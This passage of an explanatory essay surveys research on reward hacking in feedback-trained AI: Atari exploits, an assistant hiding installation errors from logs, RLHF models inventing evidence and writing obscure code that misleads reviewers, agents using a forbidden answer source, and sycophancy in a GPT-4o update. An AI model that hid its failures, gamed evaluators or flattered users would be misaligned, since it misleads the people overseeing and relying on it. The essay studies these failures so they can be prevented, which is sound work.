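Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to timing. The model can predict the labels about equally well whether it gives credit when the agent touches the key or a few frames earlier, but the difference can greatly affect the policy's behavior. Suppose the model gives 0.6 for approaching the key and 0.4 for touching it. An agent that takes the key earns 1, but then the key is gone. If backing away carries no penalty, an agent that approaches, backs away and approaches again earns 1.2, and it can keep doing this until the game ends.

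The reward model scored these agents higher than their play deserved, and their true performance fell as training went on. The original agents are a reasonable control, because they learned the same games while the reward model was still being corrected. But the experiment reveals little about what people notice. The frozen models were the best of several runs, and only the program-labelled set-ups had more than one run per game, so the labels almost certainly came from a program and were correct. The reward model scored the lead-up to an event as highly as the event itself. A person who watched the Montezuma's Revenge agent for a minute would have noticed that it hadn't picked up the key.

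### What continued feedback fixed

That is roughly why continued feedback worked. Once an agent hovers around the key, clips of it hovering appear in the comparisons. They lose to clips in which an agent takes the key, and the next version of the reward model assigns hovering less reward. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Even with continued feedback, the true score sometimes dipped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong.

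Feedback can correct an exploit only if the exploit appears in the sampled clips. After the first 500 comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues spread the other 6,300 over 500 rounds of training, an average of about 25 randomly chosen clips per round. An exploit that fills a tenth of the agent's play would appear in two or three of those clips, while one that fills a thousandth would appear about once in 40 rounds. The labelling rate also fell during training, to roughly an eleventh of its initial level. This sampling was enough to catch the Atari exploits, which earned reward through repetition and so soon filled much of the agent's play. It might well miss a rare failure that does a lot of damage each time.

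*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends continued feedback but calls it "only reactive", since the agent must misbehave before anyone can correct it. In a game, such misbehavior does no harm. The paper leaves open whether better reward models can overcome such exploits in practice, and describes this as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

Continued feedback also cannot correct a mistake that the evaluators keep making. Christiano and colleagues' method collected new comparisons throughout training, but the hand still learned to look as if it were grasping the object, and the remedy was to give the evaluators a better view.

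Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers. In Pong and Breakout, labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward learned from their choices sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised deaths, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. In games that require a lot of exploration, they preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This trapped agents in "reward pits" (the paper's term), where they repeated fruitless behaviour.

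Of the early results, those from Pong and Breakout best fit the idea that people reward what they notice. A hit is easy to see in a 1.7-second clip, and many such clips presumably don't show a point being scored. The contractors also had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. But they may have rewarded hits on purpose, as a teacher praises a beginner for returning the ball, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Each game also had only one run with a given amount of human feedback. In Pong, at least, performance improved significantly with more human labels, so the problem there was partly correctable.

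### A reward model that looked for a missing goal

In all of these cases, somebody found the problem by watching the agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell looked for such problems by examining the reward model directly. Their simplest environment was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching and covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model took two images as input, one from before each move and one from after it. The researchers trained it on the true rewards from an expert's play, so human error was not a factor.

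Michaud and colleagues then drew saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. The pixels in the "before" image mattered very little. This was odd, because an agent that has reached the goal covers it up, and only the "before" image shows where the goal had been. They guessed that the model had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

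To test the guess, they made images that would never occur in the original environment. With no goal block in the image, the model gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it gave a large negative number. The model was in effect penalising visible goals and did not detect whether the agent had reached one.

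In the original grid this does no harm, because the only way to make the goal disappear is to stand on it. Michaud and colleagues also trained policies in a grid with goals in both corners, where the model's rewards were badly wrong. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. But reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, and the policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

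A reward model can depend on the wrong feature without misleading the policy. In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time and found that the reward model relied most consistently on the score display. It detected scoring from changes in the digits. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had both blacked out the score to prevent this. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did no worse relative to the true reward after losing its main cue.

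The goal-block model would fail in a grid where the agent could make the goals disappear without reaching them. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. A policy trained there on the learned reward would head for the object and then collect the full learned reward on an empty grid, but earn no true reward. They did not run this experiment, and a policy that had already learned to walk to the goal in the original grid might ignore the object. The risk comes from reusing the reward model to train a new policy in an environment where its shortcut no longer matches the task.

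## A software assistant that hides error messages

The simulated hand could seem to grasp a ball without doing so because the camera could not show depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of problem a mathematical form. Its main example is a software assistant that installs programs on a user's computer. The assistant sees everything that happens there, but the evaluator who compares its attempts sees only a log. The assistant can add a few characters to a command to send error messages to /dev/null, which discards them. A failed installation then leaves no trace in the log.

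### True return and apparent return

Write s for the full sequence of events in an attempt and O(s) for the log it produces. The true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those events. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator has a belief B, which gives each of them a probability. The apparent return is the average of the true returns under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′),

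where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that could have happened. Suppose a log fits both a success worth 10 and a failure worth −5, and the evaluator thinks success is 80% likely. Both attempts then have an apparent return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The evaluator overestimates the failure by 12 and underestimates the success by 3.

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between logs by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the apparent returns, G_obs. The log-odds of preferring attempt s to attempt t are G_obs(s) − G_obs(t), ignoring a scale factor. Standard preference learning treats these log-odds as differences in true return, on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy.

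The policy then maximises J_obs, its average apparent return, but the developer wanted it to maximise J, its average true return. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) has the same flaw, although it trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An attempt's overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Its underestimation error is G − G_obs if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging over everything a policy does gives the policy's own errors, E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference policy:

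- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy.

Deceptive inflation occurs when the evaluator's overestimate grows and the policy looks better, even if there is no intention to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive, because getting evaluators to underestimate a policy less is usually helpful. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

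The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Let L be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let T be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. Then L must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to T.

The proof is short. At least one of an attempt's two errors is always zero, so overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy, this becomes E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J. Subtracting the equation for T from the equation for L and rearranging gives

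[E⁺(L) − E⁺(T)] + [E⁻(T) − E⁻(L)] = [J_obs(L) − J_obs(T)] + [J(T) − J(L)].

Both brackets on the right are positive because L looks better than T but is actually worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. L shows deceptive inflation if the E⁺ bracket is positive and overjustification if the E⁻ bracket is positive.

If a policy looks better than the best possible policy but is worse, the evaluator's errors must explain why it looks better. The theorem sorts those errors into two kinds but does not predict how large they will be. It also does not imply that training made the assistant worse, because it compares the assistant with the best possible policy rather than with the assistant before training.

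However, the proof works for any two policies, as long as one looks better than the other but is worse. A developer can therefore use an earlier version of the assistant as the reference. If further training raises apparent return but lowers true return, as happens in overoptimisation, the newer version must show at least one of the two behaviours relative to the older one.

### Silencing errors when installing CUDA

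In the first example, the assistant installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. It earns 10 points if that installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. If it hides a failure, it loses a further r points, because the user dislikes cover-ups.

If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing them or may have hidden a failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

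Silencing errors makes no difference when the installation succeeds, since the log records the success anyway. Only failures matter for the choice between hiding errors and logging them. A logged failure has an apparent return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has an apparent return of

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

Hiding looks better when this exceeds −4, which happens when

**h < 5 / (5 + r).**

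If r = 1, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a cover-up. If r = 20, a suspicion of 20% is enough to deter it from hiding them. The chance p that the installation succeeds does not affect these thresholds, but it does affect whether installing CUDA is a good idea. The table shows two cases with r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True return (p = 0.5, h = 0.5) | Apparent return | True return (p = 0.1, h = 0.9) | Apparent return |
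|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, the assistant learns to hide errors. The evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The assistant still installs CUDA successfully in half of its attempts, the same rate as if it logged errors, so it has not neglected the installation. But the user doesn't find out that the other attempts failed.

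In the kitchen example, staged success could overtake genuine success only by scoring higher. A hidden failure just has to look better than an admitted failure, which is much easier than outscoring success.

If p, the probability that CUDA installs successfully, is 0.5, raising the evaluator's suspicion above 83% solves the problem because the assistant then logs its errors. This doesn't work when p = 0.1. Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if p is above one third, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator assumes that the lack of CUDA output means the assistant hid an error. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten, just to log the failure. This behavior, called overjustification, reduces its score by 3.5 points.

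A more trusting evaluator would not help here either. Hiding errors looks better than stopping whenever there is any chance of success, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one. The assistant hides its failures when the evaluator's suspicion is below the threshold and displays them when it is above, but it never learns to stop.

### Printing long logs when installing NumPy

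In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python for 1 point and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. Silence now has the opposite meaning, because the installer normally logs only errors. A successful NumPy installation therefore produces the same log as stopping after Python. With a "verbose" option, the installer also reports success, but the log is long, and the user's annoyance at it subtracts r points.

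Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log contains nothing about NumPy. Such a log has an apparent return of (1 − t) × 1 + t × 6 = 1 + 5t, and the assistant gets it every time by stopping after Python. A verbose installation earns 6 − r if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or p(6 − r) on average. Stopping therefore looks better when

**t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.**

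With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. The true returns are 3 for a quiet installation, 2.5 for a verbose one and 1 for stopping. At 90% trust, stopping appears to be worth 5.5, so the assistant gives up on installing NumPy but still gets credit for it. At 10% trust, stopping appears to be worth only 1.5, so the assistant prints long logs that nobody wants.

The quiet installation does not look best at any level of trust, because it produces a visible error when it fails, while stopping always produces the same silent log as a successful quiet installation.

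With 90% trust, the assistant looks better than it is and also leaves out part of the task. If it had been installing NumPy before training, this would be neglect as well. The formal definition of overjustification is wider than its name suggests and also covers this case, even though the assistant displays nothing. The evaluator underestimates the quiet installation by 0.25 points on average and never underestimates stopping, so E⁻ falls along with the true return.

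Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation. They fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities and computed the best policy for the learned reward, varying r and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, its behaviour matched the formula except in four settings, where it used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop. The simulations are a good check on the algebra, but they can't show how suspicious real evaluators are, which determines whether an assistant would hide its errors in practice.

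### Modelling what the evaluator cannot see

The obvious remedy is to show evaluators more. Lang and colleagues propose keeping the same logs and changing how the training algorithm interprets the evaluators' choices. The algorithm treats each choice as a judgement of what the evaluator believes happened, rather than of what actually happened. It then looks for rewards that reproduce the choices after averaging over that belief. The developer has to know B to do this.

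In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's trust is 90%, so a log that shows only Python has an apparent return of 5.5. The other logs are unambiguous. Doing nothing returns 0, trying NumPy without Python fails and returns −1, and failing to install NumPy after Python returns 0. Comparing the two failures shows that having Python adds 1 point, so stopping after Python must return 1. If a quiet success returns x, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5, so the algorithm can recover x = 6 even though the evaluator never directly saw a quiet success.

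The paper tested this remedy in four settings, all with r = 1. The table shows the behaviour each method learned and its true return.

| Setting | Standard learning | Learning with the evaluator's belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | hide errors (3.0) | hide errors (3.0) | log errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | log errors (−2.5) | stop (1.0) | stop (1.0) |
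| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | stop (1.0) | quiet installation (3.0) | quiet installation (3.0) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | verbose installation (2.5) | quiet installation (3.0) | quiet installation (3.0) |

The remedy found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard learning found it in none. The remedy failed in the remaining setting because of an ambiguity that more feedback cannot remove. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant silenced errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, the true rewards of 10 and 10 fit the choices exactly as well as 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors silenced. A policy trained on the second pair would silence errors every time.

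In general, two return functions fit the same choices if, for every log, their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief. Adding a constant to a return function doesn't change the choices either. The paper writes the set of differences that average to zero as ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains everything that the belief averages to zero and im Γ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. In the NumPy example the two sets have only zero in common, so unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to a constant. In the CUDA example they also share nonzero elements, so even unlimited comparisons leave more than a constant undetermined.

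They overlap in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of those settings to luck. The real evidence for the remedy therefore comes from the two NumPy settings.

Modeling the evaluator's beliefs can even make the result worse. Suppose actions a and b look identical to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while c is visibly different and worth 2. Standard learning assigns all three the right reward and picks c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a learner that models this belief could assign 5 to a and −3 to b, which also average 1, and pick a. The learner therefore needs a way to favor safe rewards among those that fit the feedback, which the paper leaves to future work.

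### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that the same events always produce the same log is probably the least worrying one. The result that standard learning maximises apparent return depends on it. If logs vary at random, each recorded choice rate is an average over several possible logs, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Even then, the equation behind the proof holds, so a policy that looks better but is worse must still show one of the two behaviours.

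The theorem also compares exact optima, whereas most training includes a KL penalty. With a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 point better than logging them. Suppose the starting policy always tries to install CUDA and hides errors in 1% of attempts. The reweighting rule, applied to the choice of command, raises this share to 60% at b = 0.2 but only to about 3% at b = 1, so a strong penalty can keep error hiding rare.

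The evaluator's belief matters more, and in the model it is fixed and need not be accurate. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy produced the log and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true return would be equal on average. Anyone who knew that an assistant hides every failure would correctly interpret the absence of error messages. Real evaluators don't know this, and may not be able to learn it from the logs alone. Continued feedback, which fixed the Atari exploits, would help here only if evaluators learned some other way that the absence of error messages had come to mean failure.

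Better answers from evaluators would not always be enough. In another of the paper's examples, actions b and c lead to outcomes that look identical. The assistant should choose c, but c occasionally goes wrong and visibly produces a third outcome, a. However the evaluator answers, the assistant never learns to choose c, because the learned reward gives the same value to outcomes that look identical. If the reward ranks their shared appearance above a, the assistant picks b, which never goes wrong, and if it ranks a higher, the assistant picks a.

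The hardest requirement of the remedy is that the developer know the evaluators' belief. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, but an error of ten percentage points can be too large. Suppose evaluators in the NumPy example have 10% trust and the developer assumes 20%. The silent log's apparent return is 1.5, so the developer solves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2x = 1.5 and gets 3.5 for a quiet success instead of 6. The quiet installation now seems to be worth 1.75, less than the verbose one at 2.5, and the assistant goes back to printing long logs. If trust is 90% and the developer assumes 80%, the estimate is 6.6 and the assistant still does the right thing.

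These examples all use environments with a handful of states and evaluators that are formulas. The paper acknowledges that real people don't calculate expected returns or hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events. I expect this to weaken the argument for the remedy more than the argument that the problem exists, since an assistant can benefit from a misleading log however the evaluator misreads it.

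### Extensions since 2024

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features. Code, for example, might have four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The true return is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly it is present. The evaluator's score is calculated the same way, but from the features the evaluator believes are present.

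In one of their examples, the evaluator misses the only vulnerability in the sample. The feedback therefore contains no information about vulnerabilities, and even a reward that favours them fits it perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives this code −4 and the code with the missed vulnerability 1, and their other features are the same. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the second score. The developer can therefore correct for evaluators' mistakes about a feature as long as they sometimes recognise it and the developer knows when they do.

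Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developer know the belief exactly. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but do not test this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs beliefs from a model of how the environment changes and what observers see, and bounds how much errors in that model can affect the learned reward.

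Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that beliefs specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks. They add a monitor instead of modelling the evaluator's view. The monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's whole record and reports deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt as the agent finds new ways to evade it.

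In one test, small language models answered questions by searching for information, and they also had access to a source of correct answers that they were forbidden to use. With ordinary reinforcement learning on task success, the models went from almost never using that source to almost always using it, and they practically stopped succeeding without it. With the adaptive monitor, they stopped using the source and succeeded by permitted means more often than before any training. Monitors that did not adapt gave much less consistent results.

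This comparison with untrained models is evidence that rewarding outcomes alone can displace legitimate work in real language models. It provides less evidence about Lang and colleagues' remedy, because Li and colleagues removed the blind spot instead of correcting for it. Removing the blind spot works only where a complete record exists and something can read it.

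## Chat answers that persuade more than they improve

The software assistant's evaluators saw only a log. People who judge a chat answer see all of it, but they may lack the time or knowledge to check whether it is true. A policy trained on their judgements might therefore learn to write answers that pass a quick check, whether or not they are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on two tasks with known right answers, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

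### Reading questions and programs under time pressure

In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, and must pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

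Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, on three proxy rewards. For reading, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This resembled how reviewers checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward also correlated more strongly with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

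In the main experiment, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned a bonus for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows the results on 250 questions per task.

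| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that reviewers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The last row is the false positive rate, and the paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage-point rises in it. In relative terms, reviewers accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

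The first two rows also show which outputs gained the extra approval. If correctness stays the same, accepting more wrong outputs raises approval and reviewers' errors equally, while accepting more correct outputs raises approval and lowers errors. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. A style that reviewers merely liked should have helped correct programs too. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose much more than approval, so reviewers must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

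Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

### What the persuasive outputs looked like

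The reading model had already invented evidence before training, but reviewers often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the evidence it invented fit its arguments. When asked about the effects of free access to academic journals, it made up economic studies with precise figures, and a reviewer accepted the wrong answer because of the statistics. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. And it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through, as it sometimes had before training.

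The trained model's programs tended to pass every test that reviewers wrote, even when they failed most of the benchmark's tests. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, while the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The first program was laid out clearly enough for the reviewer to see that it missed a case. The second program's conditions were hard to follow, so the reviewer wrote three tests instead, and the program passed them all. Among incorrect programs, the trained model's had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

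As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and false positives rose much less than under the proxy rewards. This is good evidence that the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing in this control because it wasn't rewarded for explaining well.

### Flaws in the training set-up

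Other researchers later examined the code and found that the set-up of the reading task gave the model little chance to find the correct answers. Neither reward model was given the passage when it scored the model's answers. The policy received only the beginning, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the cut version contained enough to settle the question, it answered no for about 88% of the training examples. In their runs, the trained policy chose either A nearly every time or B nearly every time.

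If the reward model can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then under the reweighting rule, correctness should stay roughly the same while persuasive arguments become more common. Wen and colleagues observed something close to this, so the missing passage could explain much of the reading result.

The critics reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they returned to shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts were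 enough to stop the decline, but the critics didn't test which mattered.

They found smaller faults in the programming set-up, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain the programming model and doubted that these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive anyone.

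The first argument is only partly convincing. The human reviewers had the passage and three minutes to consult it, but the reward model didn't have the passage, so it was a much worse judge than the people it stood in for. The appendix's list of reward model inputs doesn't include the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences. Cutting the policy's own input has no counterpart in human review.

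The critics did not repeat the human experiments, so those results still stand. A policy trained against a reward model that couldn't check its claims became better at convincing people who could check them. This was not inevitable, because a trick that works on a reward model may look absurd to a person. The claim that normal training has an effect this large does not hold for the reading task. The programming result is stronger, because its reward came from running the program and the known faults affect a minority of problems.

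There is little evidence of neglect in any of the three set-ups, since correctness hardly changed. The loss of readability comes closest to neglect, because readability is part of a good program and two easy tests can't measure it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after training on human feedback and finds a similar result. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for instance, weasel words and empty rhetoric increased. Because the ratings measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, this supports the claim that training can make answers both more pleasing and more misleading, but not that reviewers looking for errors would miss them.

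### Length and formatting

Most people who rate chat answers aren't looking for errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. Users didn't always notice, and two chose the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests votes often depend on something other than accuracy.

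Length and formatting are obvious candidates, because a model can add words, headings and bold text without knowing anything more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to estimate their effect on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran. LMSYS added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each chat model's strength takes the place of a reward:

log-odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + Σ g × d.

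Here d is the standardised difference between the two answers on some feature, such as length or the number of headings, and g is the weight given to that feature. The regression fits the strengths and the g values together. A model that wins only because it writes at length gets less credit, because the length term accounts for some of its wins. This adjustment is called style control.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, so a typical difference in length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28. Lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of about 0.03 or less once length was in the model. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

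*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested a much larger set of features on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning per standard deviation when considered alone, 19% alongside other formatting, and 11% once length and language were added. The estimate shrinks because long answers also tend to have lists, headings and bold text, so testing one feature alone also picks up the effects of the others. Variety of vocabulary had a larger association with winning (16.8%) than either bold text or length (8.3%).

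People may have good reasons for preferring these features. An answer that explains its reasoning is usually longer, and the explanation can make it more useful and accurate. Headings help people find what they need. If style control removed only superficial appeal, the adjusted rankings should agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found that style control moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but they found no clear improvement in agreement with those tests.

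A smaller data set shows a similar pattern. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 rating points to 208, which on the usual scale lowers the best model's chance of beating the worst from about 89% to 77%. But the correlation between people's ratings and progress on benchmarks hardly changed (0.73 before and 0.72 after). Models that wrote longer answers still had higher ratings after the adjustment, with a correlation of 0.72. Either those models were better, or the adjustment missed some of the effect of length.

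Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests a better way to distinguish a style people value from one that hides errors. A valued style should raise approval of both correct and incorrect answers, while one that hides errors should mainly raise approval of incorrect ones. Votes from these websites don't record which answers were correct, so using them for this comparison would take extra work. LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational and proposes randomised trials to isolate the effects of length and formatting.

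### When a length correction fails

Developers who think a reward model favours length too much can subtract the effect of length from its scores. Whether this works depends on where they test it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published correction on five reward models. On a fixed collection of answers, the correction appeared to work, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

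The problem appeared when the researchers drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest corrected score. Among answers to the same question, the corrected scores from the four strongest reward models were now higher for shorter answers on a set of general requests. On maths problems, the corrected scores from all five models were higher for longer answers. The chosen answers got worse in some cases and better in others, and with one reward model, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

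An invented example shows how a bias can vanish overall and remain within every question:

| | Length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, short answer | 100 | 1.0 |
| Question 1, long answer | 200 | 0.0 |
| Question 2, short answer | 300 | 1.5 |
| Question 2, long answer | 400 | 0.5 |

Selection picks the shorter answer every time, even though the correlation between length and reward across all four answers is exactly zero. A developer who checks only the correlation would conclude that the reward model favors neither long nor short answers.

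Training on a corrected reward can cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. Under the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model expressed more confidence, its confidence predicted less well whether it was right, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it.

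The researchers' explanation is that reward models favor several superficial features at once, so when length is penalized, the policy shifts toward whichever of the others is still easy to increase. Dropping a phrase like "I'm not certain, but" saves words and also makes an answer sound more confident. The experiment doesn't rule out that some of the lost accuracy came from having less room to work out an answer. In either case, the correction removed the length bias, but true quality fell.

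Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can have good or bad effects depending on the starting policy. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and other features, such as confidence and flattery, in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence.

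### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Agreeing with the user is another easy way to win approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's account of what went wrong is in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

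A small change in how rewards are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, and further optimisation makes flattery more common.

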